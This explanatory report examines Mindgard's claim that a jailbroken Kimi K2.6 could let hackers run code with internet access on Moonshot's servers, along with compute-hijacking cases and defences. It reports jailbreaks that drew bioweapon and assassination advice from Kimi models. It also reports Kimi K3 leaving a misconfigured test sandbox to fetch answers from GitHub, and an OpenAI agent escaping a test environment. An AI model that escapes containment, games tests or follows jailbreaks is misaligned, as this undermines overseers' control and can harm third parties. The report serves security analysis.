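# The weakness in Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 said to let hackers run code on the company's computers

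## Moonshot, the Kimi models and the researchers who tested them

In September 2026 Mindgard, a British company that tests AI systems for security flaws, said that a compromised Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could let hackers run code on computing infrastructure and connect to the internet. *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (bdnews24.com News Service, 2026) and *פרצת אבטחה מסוכנת* ("A dangerous security breach"), from the Israeli news site Ynet (2026), each covered the weakness in about a sentence. Neither explained how the attack would work or said whether Mindgard had run such code or only judged it possible.

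### Moonshot and the two models

Moonshot AI, or Moonshot, is a startup that offers its models and chatbot under the name Kimi. By the time it released K2.6, its annual recurring revenue had passed $100 million and its valuation had reached $18 billion, according to CnTechPost's *Moonshot releases and open-sources latest model Kimi K2.6* (2026).

Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, according to its *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, just under three months after the previous model, K2.5. K2.6 accepts text, images and video and responds in text. DeepLearning.AI, in *Kimi K2.6 Challenges Open-Weights Champs*, reported that it has 1 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and ranked it that spring just behind the best closed models. Moonshot intended it for programming and for long tasks that a model carries out with little supervision.

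Of the two ways to use K2.6, the more common is as a hosted service. The model runs on its provider's computers, and users reach it through a website, an app or a programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. According to its product page, *Kimi K2.6*, Moonshot AI offers the chatbot for free and sells paid plans with more features and more advanced tools. Developers who build on the API pay by the amount of text.

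K2.6 also has open weights, which means that Moonshot has published the model's files and anyone with enough hardware can download and run them. Moonshot has not disclosed the model's training data or methods. Someone who runs K2.6 on their own hardware uses none of Moonshot's machines, so a finding about Moonshot's computers has to concern the hosted service.

The press reports identify K3 Swarm only as the other model that Mindgard tested. Kimi K3 is well documented. Moonshot released it on 16 July 2026, according to the British and American government testing bodies' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It is much larger than K2.6, with 2.8 trillion parameters by the count that SemiAnalysis reproduces. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* (2026) advertised built-in tool calling, browsing and multi-step planning.

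In Moonshot's Agent Swarm mode, one coordinating agent splits a job among as many as 300 subagents, which work at the same time. Moonshot gives the example of finding the leading creators in 100 YouTube niches, for which the system starts 100 search specialists and merges their results. K3 Swarm is most likely K3 running in this mode, though this is inferred only from the name. Mindgard made its findings in July, and Moonshot had scheduled the publication of K3's weights for July 27, so for most of the time between K3's launch and the end of July, outsiders such as Mindgard could use K3 only as a hosted service.

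### Tools, code and the internet

A language model by itself only produces text. To look something up or run a program, it writes a request to a tool, which is an ordinary piece of software. The tool carries out the request and returns the result as more text for the model to read.

Moonshot's launch post, *Kimi K2.6*, describes several benchmark tests in which the company gave the model search, web browsing and a code interpreter, which runs the code that a model writes. K2.6 scored 83.2 on BrowseComp, a test of finding information buried deep on the web, compared with 74.9 for K2.5. In one demonstration, K2.6 downloaded a small language model to a Mac and spent more than 12 hours making it run faster, using over 4,000 tool calls. Moonshot's engineers also left a K2.6 agent to work for five days on monitoring, incident response and system operations. Moonshot ran these trials itself, and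 they don't establish what it lets customers do.

Code execution means running a program on a computer, whoever asked for it. It happens whenever someone opens an app on a phone. Security specialists worry about it only when someone without permission chooses the program or the machine it runs on.

A company that runs code for strangers usually puts it in a sandbox, a closed-off environment meant to keep the code away from other systems. A web browser tab, for example, may run a game, but the game should not be able to read the photographs on the same computer.

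Outbound internet access is the ability of code in such an environment to open connections to outside machines. An office telephone that can dial any number in the world has the equivalent, and one that reaches only internal extensions lacks it. Some sandboxes allow such connections and others block them. Testers of AI models' hacking skills typically block access to outside information, as DealStreetAsia's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment* explains. (The news in that article was a claim by another firm, Frontier Security, that K3 had escaped a test environment developed by Britain's AI institute. It is a separate matter from Mindgard's findings.)

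### Whether Moonshot runs code for K2.6's users

Moonshot's own pages suggest that developers who use the API could, at least for a time, have K2.6 run code with the company's tools. In Chinese, Moonshot AI's *use official tools* listed separate tools for running code in the programming languages Python and JavaScript. The company also listed the Python tool in English and advertised it on its home page for developers, next to web search. An English version of *use official tools*, from the period when K3 was the default model, tells developers that they can switch to K2.6 by changing a single field in the request.

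According to the same documentation, developers write the code and Moonshot's platform handles "startup, scheduling, isolation, billing, and recycling". So the official tools run on machines that Moonshot manages, and the company commits to isolating them, which is the job of a sandbox. Any API customer with an account key can use the tools.

In a newer version of the page, written for a later model called K3.1 Pro, Moonshot AI still lists web search and nine other tools but no longer lists the Python and JavaScript tools. The company gives no reason on the page. It may have withdrawn the tools, moved them or tidied the page, and no source connects the change with Mindgard. Moonshot AI again promises isolation but does not describe how it works.

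The pages are less clear about whether people who chat with Kimi on the website or in the app can run code. Moonshot offers a test version of K2.6's Agent Swarm to members on three of its plans. Members can watch the agents call tools and visit websites, view what Moonshot calls "intermediate processes for code generation or analysis", and receive charts, spreadsheets and working website code at the end. Some of that probably involves running code, but Moonshot does not state outright that subscribers can run code of their own choosing, and its K2.6 product page does not offer this to free users either.

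The API documentation is mainly a reason for caution about the compute weakness. If Moonshot sold code execution as a feature, an outsider was using the service as intended just by running a program on its computers. A weakness would have to involve something more, such as what the program could access. Nobody has publicly tied Mindgard's statement to the Python tool or any other named part of the service.

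### Mindgard and its interest in the finding

Mindgard grew out of Lancaster University, in north-west England. Peter Garraghan, who founded the company in 2022 and is now its chief science officer, is also a professor in distributed systems at Lancaster and directs an AI security laboratory there, according to Lancaster University's *Professor Peter Garraghan*. Ynet described Mindgard's researchers as working from the university, which is slightly imprecise. Lancaster University's *Major funding boost for Lancaster AI spin-out company* describes Mindgard as a spin-out, a private company that commercialises research begun at the university, and says it has bases in London and Boston.

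Mindgard sells a platform and expertise for red teaming, which means attacking a customer's AI systems before someone hostile does. It has customers in finance, pharmaceuticals, gaming, semiconductors and healthcare, and investors led by the venture capital firm Album VC put US$30 million into it in one funding round. Mindgard presents itself to customers partly through the flaws it has published. On its website, it says it has publicly disclosed more than 175 AI vulnerabilities and that what it learned from them strengthens its product. When Lancaster announced the funding, it also mentioned the front-page headlines Mindgard had earned by finding problems in ChatGPT, the coding tool Cursor and Google's Antigravity.

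Mindgard therefore gains when a finding about a famous model gets attention, especially if the finding is alarming. Lancaster has a stake as well (its head of research commercialisation called Mindgard a "perfect showcase"), so the university's praise is not an independent check on the firm's work. Such interests are common in computer security, where companies with something to sell publish much of the research. A firm that depends on its disclosures would also suffer if one turned out to be false. Still, these interests are a reason to want the technical evidence, particularly for a claim about what hackers "could" do.

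### The jailbreak

Most of the attention went to Mindgard's other finding. Developers use training and filters, known as guardrails, that are meant to make a model refuse harmful requests. A model with working guardrails will explain how to store bleach safely but refuse to help someone poison a neighbour. A jailbreak is a set of instructions that gets a model to ignore its guardrails.

In July 2026, Mindgard's researchers jailbroke both K2.6 and K3 Swarm and got them to give advice on making biological weapons and carrying out assassinations. Garraghan said that a jailbroken Kimi went beyond what it was asked and would "freely offer up recommendations" on other nefarious topics, bdnews24.com reported, citing the BBC.

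## What Mindgard said about running code on Moonshot's computers

Press reports agree that Mindgard made its claim about K2.6 and was describing a possible attack rather than one that had happened. They differ on whose computers are involved, who might be attacked and how much control the hackers would gain.

Mindgard published its findings in a blog post on 12 September 2026, according to bdnews24.com. Searches did not turn up the post, so the comparison below relies on three press reports from late September and early October, which are probably not independent. bdnews24.com credits the BBC, and Ynet quotes what Mindgard's founder, Garraghan, told the BBC. Monitor's *Kitajska umetna inteligenca dala navodila za izdelavo biološkega orožja* (2026) ("Chinese artificial intelligence gave instructions for making a biological weapon"), a short item from a Slovenian computer magazine, names no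 source but makes much the same points. If all three rely on one BBC article, their agreement is little extra evidence.

| | bdnews24.com, 30 September | Monitor, 30 September | Ynet, 1 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | K2.6 | K2.6 | "At least" K2.6 |
| Whose computers | "Its" | Moonshot's | Moonshot's |
| Danger | K2.6 becomes a launchpad for cyberattacks | K2.6 becomes a launchpad for cyberattacks | K2.6 is open to a cyberattack |
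| Mindgard's position | "Believed" it | Warned of it | Claims it |
| What hackers could do | Run code and connect to the internet | Run code and connect to the internet | The same in the article; "take over computing resources" in the summary |

### How the reports differ

None of the reports says whether Mindgard found or ruled out the compute weakness in K3 Swarm, the other model it jailbroke. Ynet's "at least" leaves the question open, though the reporter may only have been cautious. The summary above Ynet's article mentions two jailbroken models and then the weakness, without saying which model has it, so someone who read only the summary could assume that both do.

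The "its" in bdnews24.com's report could refer to Moonshot's computers or to any computers running K2.6. Because K2.6 has open weights, a hospital could run its own copy, and the second reading would put the hospital's machines at risk. Ynet and Monitor both name Moonshot, so the claim is more likely about the hosted service. But if their reporters worked from a sentence with the same ambiguous "its", they may have assumed it meant Moonshot's computers.

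Ynet presents K2.6 as a possible target, while the other two present it as a base for attacks on others. Both could be true, since someone able to run code on Moonshot's computers might harm Moonshot and, with outbound internet access, might also attack a bank from there. The second account better explains why Mindgard mentioned the internet, since attackers need to reach their targets.

It is also unclear what would connect to the internet. K2.6 is working as intended when it looks something up with Moonshot's web search tool. Mindgard's claim is more serious if it means that code chosen by hackers could reach the internet.

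No report quotes Mindgard directly on the compute weakness, and "believed" is bdnews24.com's paraphrase. If the word is accurate, Mindgard thought the attack was possible but had not necessarily carried it out. Ynet adds that Mindgard made the claim after its tests, which links the claim to the July work but not to any particular result. In its summary, Ynet says more firmly that the researchers "identified" a weakness, but still says only that hackers "might" be able to use it.

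The summary is also the only place where any of the three outlets mentions a takeover. Ynet's own article says only that hackers might run code on Moonshot's computing resources, which a person can do without controlling the machine. The article is the better guide to what Mindgard said. Ynet's headline mentions a "dangerous security breach", but it continues with Chinese models teaching researchers to make biological weapons, so the phrase does not refer to a break-in at Moonshot.

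Fox News' *Chinese AI model investigated after researcher says it provided instructions for bioweapons* (2026) does not mention the claim about running code on Moonshot's computers, although the channel spoke to Garraghan (whose name it spells "Garrigan"). Garraghan said that Kimi could be manipulated into giving information on developing malware and planning terrorist attacks with real-time data. Neither claim implies that hackers could run code on Moonshot's computers, since a model can write malware without running it and find current information with an ordinary search tool. Garraghan also said that Mindgard had seen "these problems" in American models. In context, he seems to have meant harmful advice, so the remark is not evidence that other companies' computers have a similar weakness.

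### What is not public

General searches found no demonstration that hackers could run code on Moonshot's computers, such as a recording of a harmless program running there without permission. They also found no vulnerability identifier, no confirmation from anyone outside Mindgard and no report of hackers using the weakness. There was no separate search for each item, so the searches could have missed something.

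Some of these gaps are only weak evidence for or against the claim. A vulnerability identifier is a catalogue number, often beginning with "CVE", that people use to refer to the same flaw. It is most useful when customers have to install a fix themselves, and a company that repairs its own hosted service may never request one. Outsiders would also have difficulty spotting misuse, because Moonshot controls the machines and the records of what ran on them.

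The lack of a demonstration or outside confirmation matters more, because without either, the only public support for the claim is Mindgard's word. Moonshot has said it is reviewing the firm's findings, but none of the reports includes confirmation from Moonshot that this one is correct.

The press reports don't give a technical description either. Mindgard may have given one in its blog post, since its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* lists the blog as a place where it publishes flaws. According to Ynet, Mindgard held back key details of how it got the models to ignore their guardrails, but Ynet does not say whether Mindgard also held back details of the weakness said to let hackers run code on Moonshot's computers. Security researchers often withhold such details to keep criminals from using them, so their absence would not by itself mean that Mindgard lacked evidence.

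## What it means to take over computing resources

The phrase in Ynet's summary, "take over computing resources", could describe anything from running one small program in a sandbox to controlling a company's servers. It can cover four conditions:

- An outsider's code runs inside a sandbox.
- That code also has outbound internet access.
- The code gets out of the sandbox into the provider's systems.
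- The outsider controls those systems.

The press reports about K2.6 indicate that Mindgard at least believed it was possible to run code with outbound internet access. They do not establish that anyone could escape a sandbox or control Moonshot's systems.

### What the outsider gains and who suffers

Someone whose code runs in a sandbox can use a processor and some memory, which is enough to sort a spreadsheet or run a long calculation. Nobody loses if the provider allows this and charges for it. If an outsider avoids paying, the provider pays for the electricity and hardware, or a customer may get the bill if the outsider used that customer's account. Other customers should be safe, because sandboxes are largely meant to keep customers apart, but they might wait longer when the machines are busy.

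Outbound internet access also puts people outside the service at risk. The code could contact a bank's computers, and the bank would see traffic coming from the AI provider rather than from the outsider. The provider might then have to answer complaints, or find that other companies had blocked its addresses. If a customer has uploaded a payroll file to the same sandbox, the code might send the outsider a copy. Outbound access also makes the computing time more valuable because it allows uses such as cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn coins by doing calculations for a currency's network and must be connected to that network.

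Code that escapes the sandbox can reach things the provider meant to keep from it. Depending on where the code ends up, those might include other customers' files, the provider's software or the passwords that internal systems use to log in to each other. This could harm customers who have never run code on the service. An attacker may still gain little, because the machine might hold nothing of value or the code might have permission to read only a few files.

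Most readers would probably understand "take over" to mean that an outsider controls the provider's systems. That person could read customers' conversations, change the model's answers, use the provider's most expensive chips or shut the service down. The harm could extend to people who have never heard of the provider, such as shoppers using a store's chatbot that runs on the provider's model.

### Where the claim about K2.6 fits

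bdnews24.com reported that hackers could run code and connect to the internet, and they could do both from a sandbox with an open internet connection. Such a sandbox would also be enough for K2.6 to become the launchpad for cyberattacks described in the warning, since a hacker can attack a bank from one machine without controlling the rest of the data centre.

A sandbox on Moonshot's computers is part of the company's infrastructure, though the word may suggest something larger, and code running inside the sandbox uses Moonshot's processors. None of the three reports that describe the claim mentions an escape from the sandbox, access to other customers' data or control of servers.

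The press reports don't mention a sandbox either, so the more serious conditions remain possible. Mindgard may have found something worse than the press described, or K2.6's code may run without a sandbox, already among the provider's systems. Moonshot's promise to isolate the code that its official tools run makes the lack of a sandbox less likely, at least for those tools, but it is little evidence of how well the isolation works.

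Ynet's summary could also be right in a weaker sense. Compute hijacking means using someone else's computing resources without permission. A person can do that from inside a sandbox or with a stolen password, without controlling the systems that supply the computing. In this sense, hackers could "take over" some of Moonshot's processor time while Moonshot kept control of its servers.

### Code execution can be a feature

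The strongest objection to calling this a weakness is that several AI services run users' code on purpose. When someone asks a chatbot to turn a spreadsheet into a chart, the model may write a short program, which the service runs in a sandbox. A researcher who got a program to run in that sandbox would have been using the product as intended.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, took this position in the rules of its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) quoted the November 2024 rules in *OpenAI Public Bug Bounty*. OpenAI excluded code execution inside its sandboxed Python tool because it was "an intended product feature", so a report that showed only that ChatGPT had run someone's program would have earned nothing.

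The objection fits K2.6 well. NVIDIA (2026), a chipmaker that also offers the model to developers, lists long coding jobs and problems that need hundreds of tool calls in a row among the model's main uses. A model that could not run programs would be poorly suited to such work. Moonshot's own code tools may already have offered developers part of what Mindgard described.

OpenAI treated code that ran outside the sandbox differently from code that ran inside it. Researchers who thought their code had run outside had to submit technical details showing where it ran, presumably because it is easy to mistake the inside of a sandbox for the provider's real servers. Specialists such as Mindgard's researchers are less likely than an amateur to make that mistake, but the press reports don't indicate what Mindgard's researchers checked.

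OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its safety bounty and sends reports of users getting features, data or functions "beyond authorized permissions" to its separate security scheme. A sensible test for K2.6 is likewise whether hackers could do something that Moonshot had not permitted.

These rules are only OpenAI's, and their wording may have changed since 2024. They also determine only which reports qualify for a reward, not whether a flaw is dangerous. The Zero Day Initiative, which reports flaws to software makers, treated poor sandbox isolation as a vulnerability in an advisory about a product that runs JavaScript. The vendor reproduced the behaviour but then rejected the report in April 2026 as out of scope for its bounty.

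### How a feature becomes a weakness

A service designed to run code can still run it unsafely. The clearest case is a failure of isolation, where one customer's program can read another customer's files. That is a security flaw even if the provider openly advertises code execution.

Missing limits can also turn a feature into a weakness. A program that runs for ten seconds costs the provider almost nothing, but if the provider doesn't limit use, anyone can run programs for weeks on hundreds of machines without paying, which costs the provider a great deal.

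Internet access is harder to judge. Code that makes charts rarely needs to contact a stranger's computer, so unrestricted connections would add risk for little benefit. But cloud companies routinely rent out machines with internet access, and people don't generally consider that a flaw in itself. These companies usually know who is paying, and they can cut off a customer who attacks others. It would be harder to justify an AI service giving the same access to people it could not identify or stop.

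A developer who rents a machine and runs a program on it is responsible for the result. But if hackers could choose what runs in another customer's session, that customer could lose data or money without having done anything unusual. bdnews24.com's phrase "a compromised Kimi K2.6" could describe such a case or hackers using their own accounts.

The mention of the internet in Mindgard's claim is therefore more worrying than the mention of code. The press reports don't include the details an outsider would need to decide whether K2.6 had a real weakness: which connections Moonshot meant to allow, what limits it set and what the code could reach.

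### What compute hijacking costs

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has published an unusually detailed account of a theft of this kind. According to METR (2026), attackers stole one of its API keys in March 2026. An API key works like a password, letting a program use a model and charge that use to an account. Over three weeks, the attackers used about $600,000 worth of publicly available models, an average of nearly $30,000 a day.

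METR did not lose that money, because the models' developer had given it the credits for free. But that also meant there was no bill to alert anyone to the theft, and METR could not set a spending limit on that kind of key at the time. Its staff were used to running very large tests and seeing odd error messages, many of which meant nothing. Not everyone could see on the usage dashboard when requests were hitting the developer's limits.

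The investigation found no compromise beyond the single key, and METR believes the attackers saw no sensitive information. The attackers used $600,000 worth of the developer's models without needing to control its computers.

ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* pointed out that other victims might have had to pay. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* described a team of three developers in Mexico who normally spent $180 a month. They said that in February someone used their key to run up charges of about $82,000 in two days on Gemini, Google's family of AI models. One of the developers gave these figures in a post and said Google had not offered to adjust the bill.

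Larger organisations have lost more. Mandiant, Google's security business, responded to several thefts of access to AI models in 2026, at companies in finance, retail, technology and transport. Muncaster (2026) reported in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* that fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a day in some incidents, and that the total reached $1 million at some organisations before anyone cut off the access. These cases came from Mandiant's own customers, so they are probably worse than average.

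Thieves can use the models or sell access to them. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), the report behind Mandiant's figures, describes underground markets for credentials to AI models. Some attackers seem to want only to harm the victim. Business Standard (2026) reported that the security company CrowdStrike had identified "cost harvesting", in which attackers generate AI activity to increase the victim's bill.

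In most of these cases the thieves used a customer's account. If hackers ran code on Moonshot's own computers, Moonshot itself could bear the loss, as two cloud providers did in an older American case. Charles Parks took more than $3.5 million worth of computing from them between January and August 2021 and used it to mine nearly $1 million in cryptocurrency, according to *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York. In August 2025 a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison.

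Parks obtained the computing by lying to the providers about who he was and what he was doing, so he did not have to control their systems. He earned less than 30 cents for every dollar of computing he took. Mining can therefore be worthwhile for a thief even when anyone paying for the computing would lose heavily.

Microsoft (2026) investigated three break-ins at systems that companies use to run AI applications and connect them to models and data. The attackers wanted to make money from the computing power, but they also looked for passwords, keys and ways to keep their access. A victim who stops the unauthorised computing may therefore still have to deal with stolen passwords.

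None of these figures is an estimate of what Moonshot could lose. A stolen API key lets a thief use an expensive model, whereas a sandbox for short programs probably provides a small share of an ordinary processor. The loss would depend on how many sandboxes hackers could use and for how long, and Moonshot has not published those limits.

### General defences

Restricting connections is the defence most relevant to Mindgard's claim. Microsoft recommends blocking outbound traffic by default and allowing only the destinations that a system needs. For example, a sandbox might let a program download a charting library from an approved site but not contact a bank. Hackers who could run code in the sandbox would find it much harder to attack other systems from it.

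Isolation limits what hackers could reach inside the provider. METR now keeps its public applications in an environment separate from its internal systems, so that a mistake in a public application cannot expose internal data. Microsoft also advises companies to give each service only the permissions it needs. With fewer permissions, code that escapes a sandbox can read or change less.

Usage limits reduce the cost. Microsoft suggests giving each team its own key with a spending limit instead of sharing one powerful key. After the theft, METR added spending alerts where it could. A limit is safer than an alert because it works even if nobody is watching, but it can interrupt legitimate work. A company that runs its customer service on an AI model may prefer an unexpected bill to a chatbot that stops answering.

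Logging, or keeping records of what ran and what it contacted, lets staff notice an attack and work out the damage afterwards, but doesn't stop the attack by itself. METR has extended its logging of database queries and API use, and it now monitors keys for unusual activity. Logs of this kind would be the best evidence of whether anyone had misused K2.6 on Moonshot's computers.

All of these defences are harder to apply to a model like K2.6 than to ordinary software. Moonshot promotes K2.6 for jobs that last days and involve thousands of tool calls, and a sandbox with no internet access would rule out some of that work. Heavy use is also a poor sign of theft when customers are expected to use the service heavily. METR missed a three-week theft partly for that reason, even though it only had to distinguish the thieves' use from its own staff's.

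## Whether the weakness is separate from the jailbreak

Ynet's summary says the researchers got past the guardrails of two models and "even" identified a weakness, which presents the weakness as an additional finding. bdnews24.com attributes the risk to a "compromised" K2.6, which suggests that hackers would have to jailbreak the model first. Both accounts can be right, because "separate" could mean that the weakness causes a different harm, that it lies in a different part of the service, or that hackers can use it without the jailbreak.

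The press reports clearly point to a different harm from the jailbreak's. Advice on biological weapons is dangerous wherever the model runs, because a reader might act on it. A hacker who runs code on Moonshot's computers could harm the company, or anyone the code is used to attack, even if the hacker learns nothing from the model.

The reports suggest, less clearly, that hackers would need the jailbreak. Monitor says most explicitly that breaking K2.6's safety structures could let hackers run their own code on Moonshot's computers. bdnews24.com's word "compromised" is less specific, since security specialists use it for anything an attacker has gained control of, but it comes just after a description of jailbroken models. Ynet doesn't mention that hackers would need a jailbreak. If all three outlets relied on the BBC, Monitor's wording may only be its editors' interpretation of the same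 BBC sentence.

Even if hackers need the jailbreak, it may not be enough to let them run code on Moonshot's computers. Mindgard also jailbroke K3 Swarm, but the reports mention the weakness only for K2.6. This is weak evidence, because Mindgard may not have checked K3 Swarm for the weakness, or the two models may have had different tools.

None of the reports identifies the faulty part.

### Model faults and hosting faults

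A model fault is a fault in the model's behavior, for example when K2.6 complies with a request it should refuse. A hosting fault is a fault in the sandbox, tools, internet connections or permissions around the model. Suppose K2.6 complies with a request to run a program that attacks a bank, and the sandbox lets the program contact the bank. The model and the hosting have both failed, because either could have stopped the attack.

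The distinction matters most for repairs. Moonshot can close a connection on its own computers without changing K2.6, and that protects everyone at once. A fault in the model's weights is also in every downloaded copy, and Moonshot cannot recall them.

Guardrails can be built into the model or added by the service that runs it. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared K3 on Moonshot's own service, where a provider's filter was active, with the official weights on another company's service, which had no such filter. Two people using the same model may therefore face different guardrails, and a jailbreak on one service may not work in the same way on another. The audit did not cover K2.6.

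Researchers could narrow down the fault by running a different model on the same computers. If hackers could do the same things with that model, the hosting would be at fault, regardless of which requests K2.6 had complied with. The press reports don't mention such a comparison.

### Would better refusals solve the problem?

If hackers have to jailbreak K2.6 first, Moonshot could try to make the model better at refusing. This would remove the problem if outsiders could reach the computers only through the model and Moonshot could make the model refuse reliably.

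The first premise is plausible for the attack that Mindgard described, since the reports present K2.6 as the way in, but it is doubtful for the service as a whole. If a developer can send a program directly to one of Moonshot's code tools, the model can't refuse it. A flaw in the software around the model could also let someone in without involving the model.

The second premise has more evidence against it. Mindgard got past the guardrails of both models it tested. UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American testing bodies, found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking during their evaluations. In November 2026, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reported that this newer model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with as many as 99.4% once its safeguards were bypassed. Moonshot told Mindgard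 that its models had a "high refusal rate", which could therefore be true even if their safeguards offer little protection against a determined attacker.

The security specialist Bruce Schneier goes further, arguing in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (Schneier on Security) that K3 cannot have guardrails at all because it is free and open. That is a strong objection to relying on refusals to prevent harmful advice, since people can alter their own copies of a model. It matters less for the compute weakness, because removing the guardrails from a private copy gives no access to Moonshot's computers, where the company still chooses which version of the model to run and which filters to add.

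A model may also fail to refuse because the request looks harmless. A program that downloads and opens a file could be part of an ordinary coding job or an attack, and the model may not have enough information to tell which. If K2.6 refused every such request, it would be much less useful for the programming work that Moonshot promotes.

For these reasons, security engineers use several barriers, an approach called defence in depth, rather than relying on a model's refusals alone. A model that refuses 999 out of 1,000 harmful requests still carries out one, and an attacker may need only one. A rule that blocks connections to unknown computers works however persuasive the request was. The public versions of the American closed models in the UK AISI and CAISI assessment, for example, have system-level safeguards, which the testers had disabled to measure what the models could do.

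Sandboxes can fail too. According to Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026), an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment in July 2026 after finding a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker. Refusals are still worth improving because they may stop an attack that a faulty sandbox would let through.

Moonshot has since tried an approach that does not depend on refusals. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reported that when the company introduced K3.1 Pro in October, it said it had removed hacking-related data from the model's training while keeping general coding skills. A model with less hacking knowledge gives an attacker less help even after a jailbreak. But removing the data would not fix a hosting fault, and hackers who brought their own program would not need the model's knowledge.

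### Who is exposed

If the press reports are right that the computers belong to Moonshot, the company is the most directly exposed. It would pay for the computing and have to deal with any blocked addresses, and only Moonshot can repair its hosting.

A jailbreak alone may not endanger users of the hosted service, because jailbreaking a chatbot normally affects only the jailbreaker's own conversation. Other users would be at risk if code could get out of its sandbox, one of the four conditions that "take over" might cover, or if hackers could make the model act in someone else's session. Users who had given Kimi sensitive data, such as a customer list, would then have more to lose.

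Third parties, such as a bank with no connection to Moonshot, are most at risk in the "launchpad" scenario. It is hard to say how much Kimi itself would add to such an attack. In the UK AISI and CAISI assessment, K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. The testers estimated that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and K2.6 is older and smaller than K3. Hackers with enough hardware could also run either model themselves, so Moonshot's computers would mainly give them free computing and someone else's internet address.

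The risk to people who run K2.6 on their own machines depends on their set-up. A fault in the model would affect them, but a fault in Moonshot's hosting would not. If a hospital uses K2.6 to summarise documents and the software around the model has no code or internet tools, a jailbreak might produce harmful text but could not by itself start a program. If the hospital connects the same model to a tool that runs code, gives that tool internet access and lets the public use the chatbot, its own computers face much the same danger that Mindgard described.

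The hospital would also have to protect itself, because Moonshot could not install a filter or close a connection there. A company that hosts K2.6 for paying customers has the same responsibility on a larger scale. Its customers might reasonably ask about its sandbox and filters, since they could not learn much about them from Moonshot's own.

### The Kimi K3 test incident of August 2026

Mindgard's claim is different from an incident that became public on 6 August 2026, when Frontier Security, an American startup, said that K3 had reached the internet during a test of how well it could do defensive security work. Frontier ran the test in a sandbox built with Inspect, free software from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). K3 reached GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and got the answers there instead of solving the problems, according to Ticong (2026), in *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub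 During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*.

The August incident involved no attacker, and nobody had jailbroken K3 or told it to leave Frontier's sandbox. The sandbox's network settings allowed some outside connections that Frontier had expected to be blocked, and K3 did not break into anyone's systems. Mindgard's claim concerns a different model, K2.6, and people who would deliberately use it to run code on computers that were probably Moonshot's.

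Frontier and AISI disagreed about who was to blame. Yaron Singer, Frontier's chief executive, acknowledged "a leak in the sandbox" but said K3's use of it suggested the model lacked internal guardrails. He told Bloomberg, in a report carried by Insurance Journal, that this made K3 "a very good hacking model". Moonshot did not immediately comment.

AISI called the claims "inaccurate and irresponsible" in a statement that Ticong quotes. It said that users are responsible for configuring Inspect and that it had published detailed guidance. It told Bloomberg that it had not been involved in the test, that its tool had no "inherent vulnerability" and that Frontier had offered no evidence for its claims. AISI said the problems "result from how they chose to configure the tool". Frontier said it had not intentionally enabled internet access.

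AISI has the better case on the sandbox. Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment* reported that Frontier itself attributed the escape to a misconfiguration, not to an unknown flaw in the software. Frontier may have found the settings confusing, but that does not mean the tool could not contain a model.

AISI's statement does not settle whether K3 should have stayed inside. Singer's criticism of the model is fair to the extent that K3 took a shortcut its testers did not want. But the shortcut is weak evidence that Kimi is unusual. AISI had published research in July showing that every model it tested sometimes cheated to reach a goal, according to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026). The Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment, researchers say* reported a warning from Frontier's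 researchers that other models with similar access could probably find the same shortcut.

Using an open connection also doesn't show much hacking skill. The UK AISI and CAISI assessment is better evidence of K3's skill, and it placed K3 significantly below the leading models. It supports Singer's concern about guardrails more than his description of K3 as a very good hacking model.

Frontier's strongest point is that anyone could download K3, whereas the American models in similar incidents that summer were unreleased or had safeguards that testers had deliberately lowered, as The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) explained. Someone who gives K3 tools and a poorly configured sandbox at home or at work could therefore have the same problem. Like Microsoft, Frontier recommended blocking network access by default. It also advised checking both the model's actions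 and its final answer.

The August incident is a reason not to rely on refusals alone. Frontier had asked K3 to do legitimate work, so the model had no harmful request to refuse, and only the sandbox's settings could reliably have kept it off the internet. The incident is not evidence that Mindgard's claim is true, because it provides no information about the sandboxes or connections on Moonshot's service.

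## How the finding was disclosed and how Moonshot responded

Mindgard emailed Moonshot about its findings on 27 July 2026 and published them 47 days later. Mindgard says Moonshot got in touch only after the BBC asked Moonshot for comment. Moonshot has since said it is holding an internal review and talking to Mindgard, but in its reported statements it has not addressed the claim that hackers could run code on its computers.

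### The timeline

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the first email |
|---|---|---|
| July | Mindgard gets past the guardrails of K2.6 and K3 Swarm | |
| 27 July | Mindgard emails Moonshot | 0 |
| About 3 August | Mindgard follows up | 7 |
| 12 September | Mindgard publishes its blog post | 47 |
| September, day not reported | The BBC asks Moonshot for comment, and Moonshot then contacts Mindgard | Unknown |
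| By 30 September | The BBC publishes its report | 65 or fewer |
| 1 October | Ynet publishes its report | 66 |
| 24 October | Moonshot introduces Kimi K3.1 Pro | 89 |

The dates of the emails come from Mindgard, as reported by the BBC. bdnews24.com gives them in English, and Song (2026) gives the same sequence in *중국 문샷AI 키미, 탈옥에 뚫려 생물무기·암살법 내놨다* ("China's Moonshot AI Kimi, cracked by a jailbreak, gave bioweapon and assassination methods"), for the Korean news site Wikitree. No report mentions Moonshot disputing the dates, and if the company had replied in August, it would have had good reason to say so.

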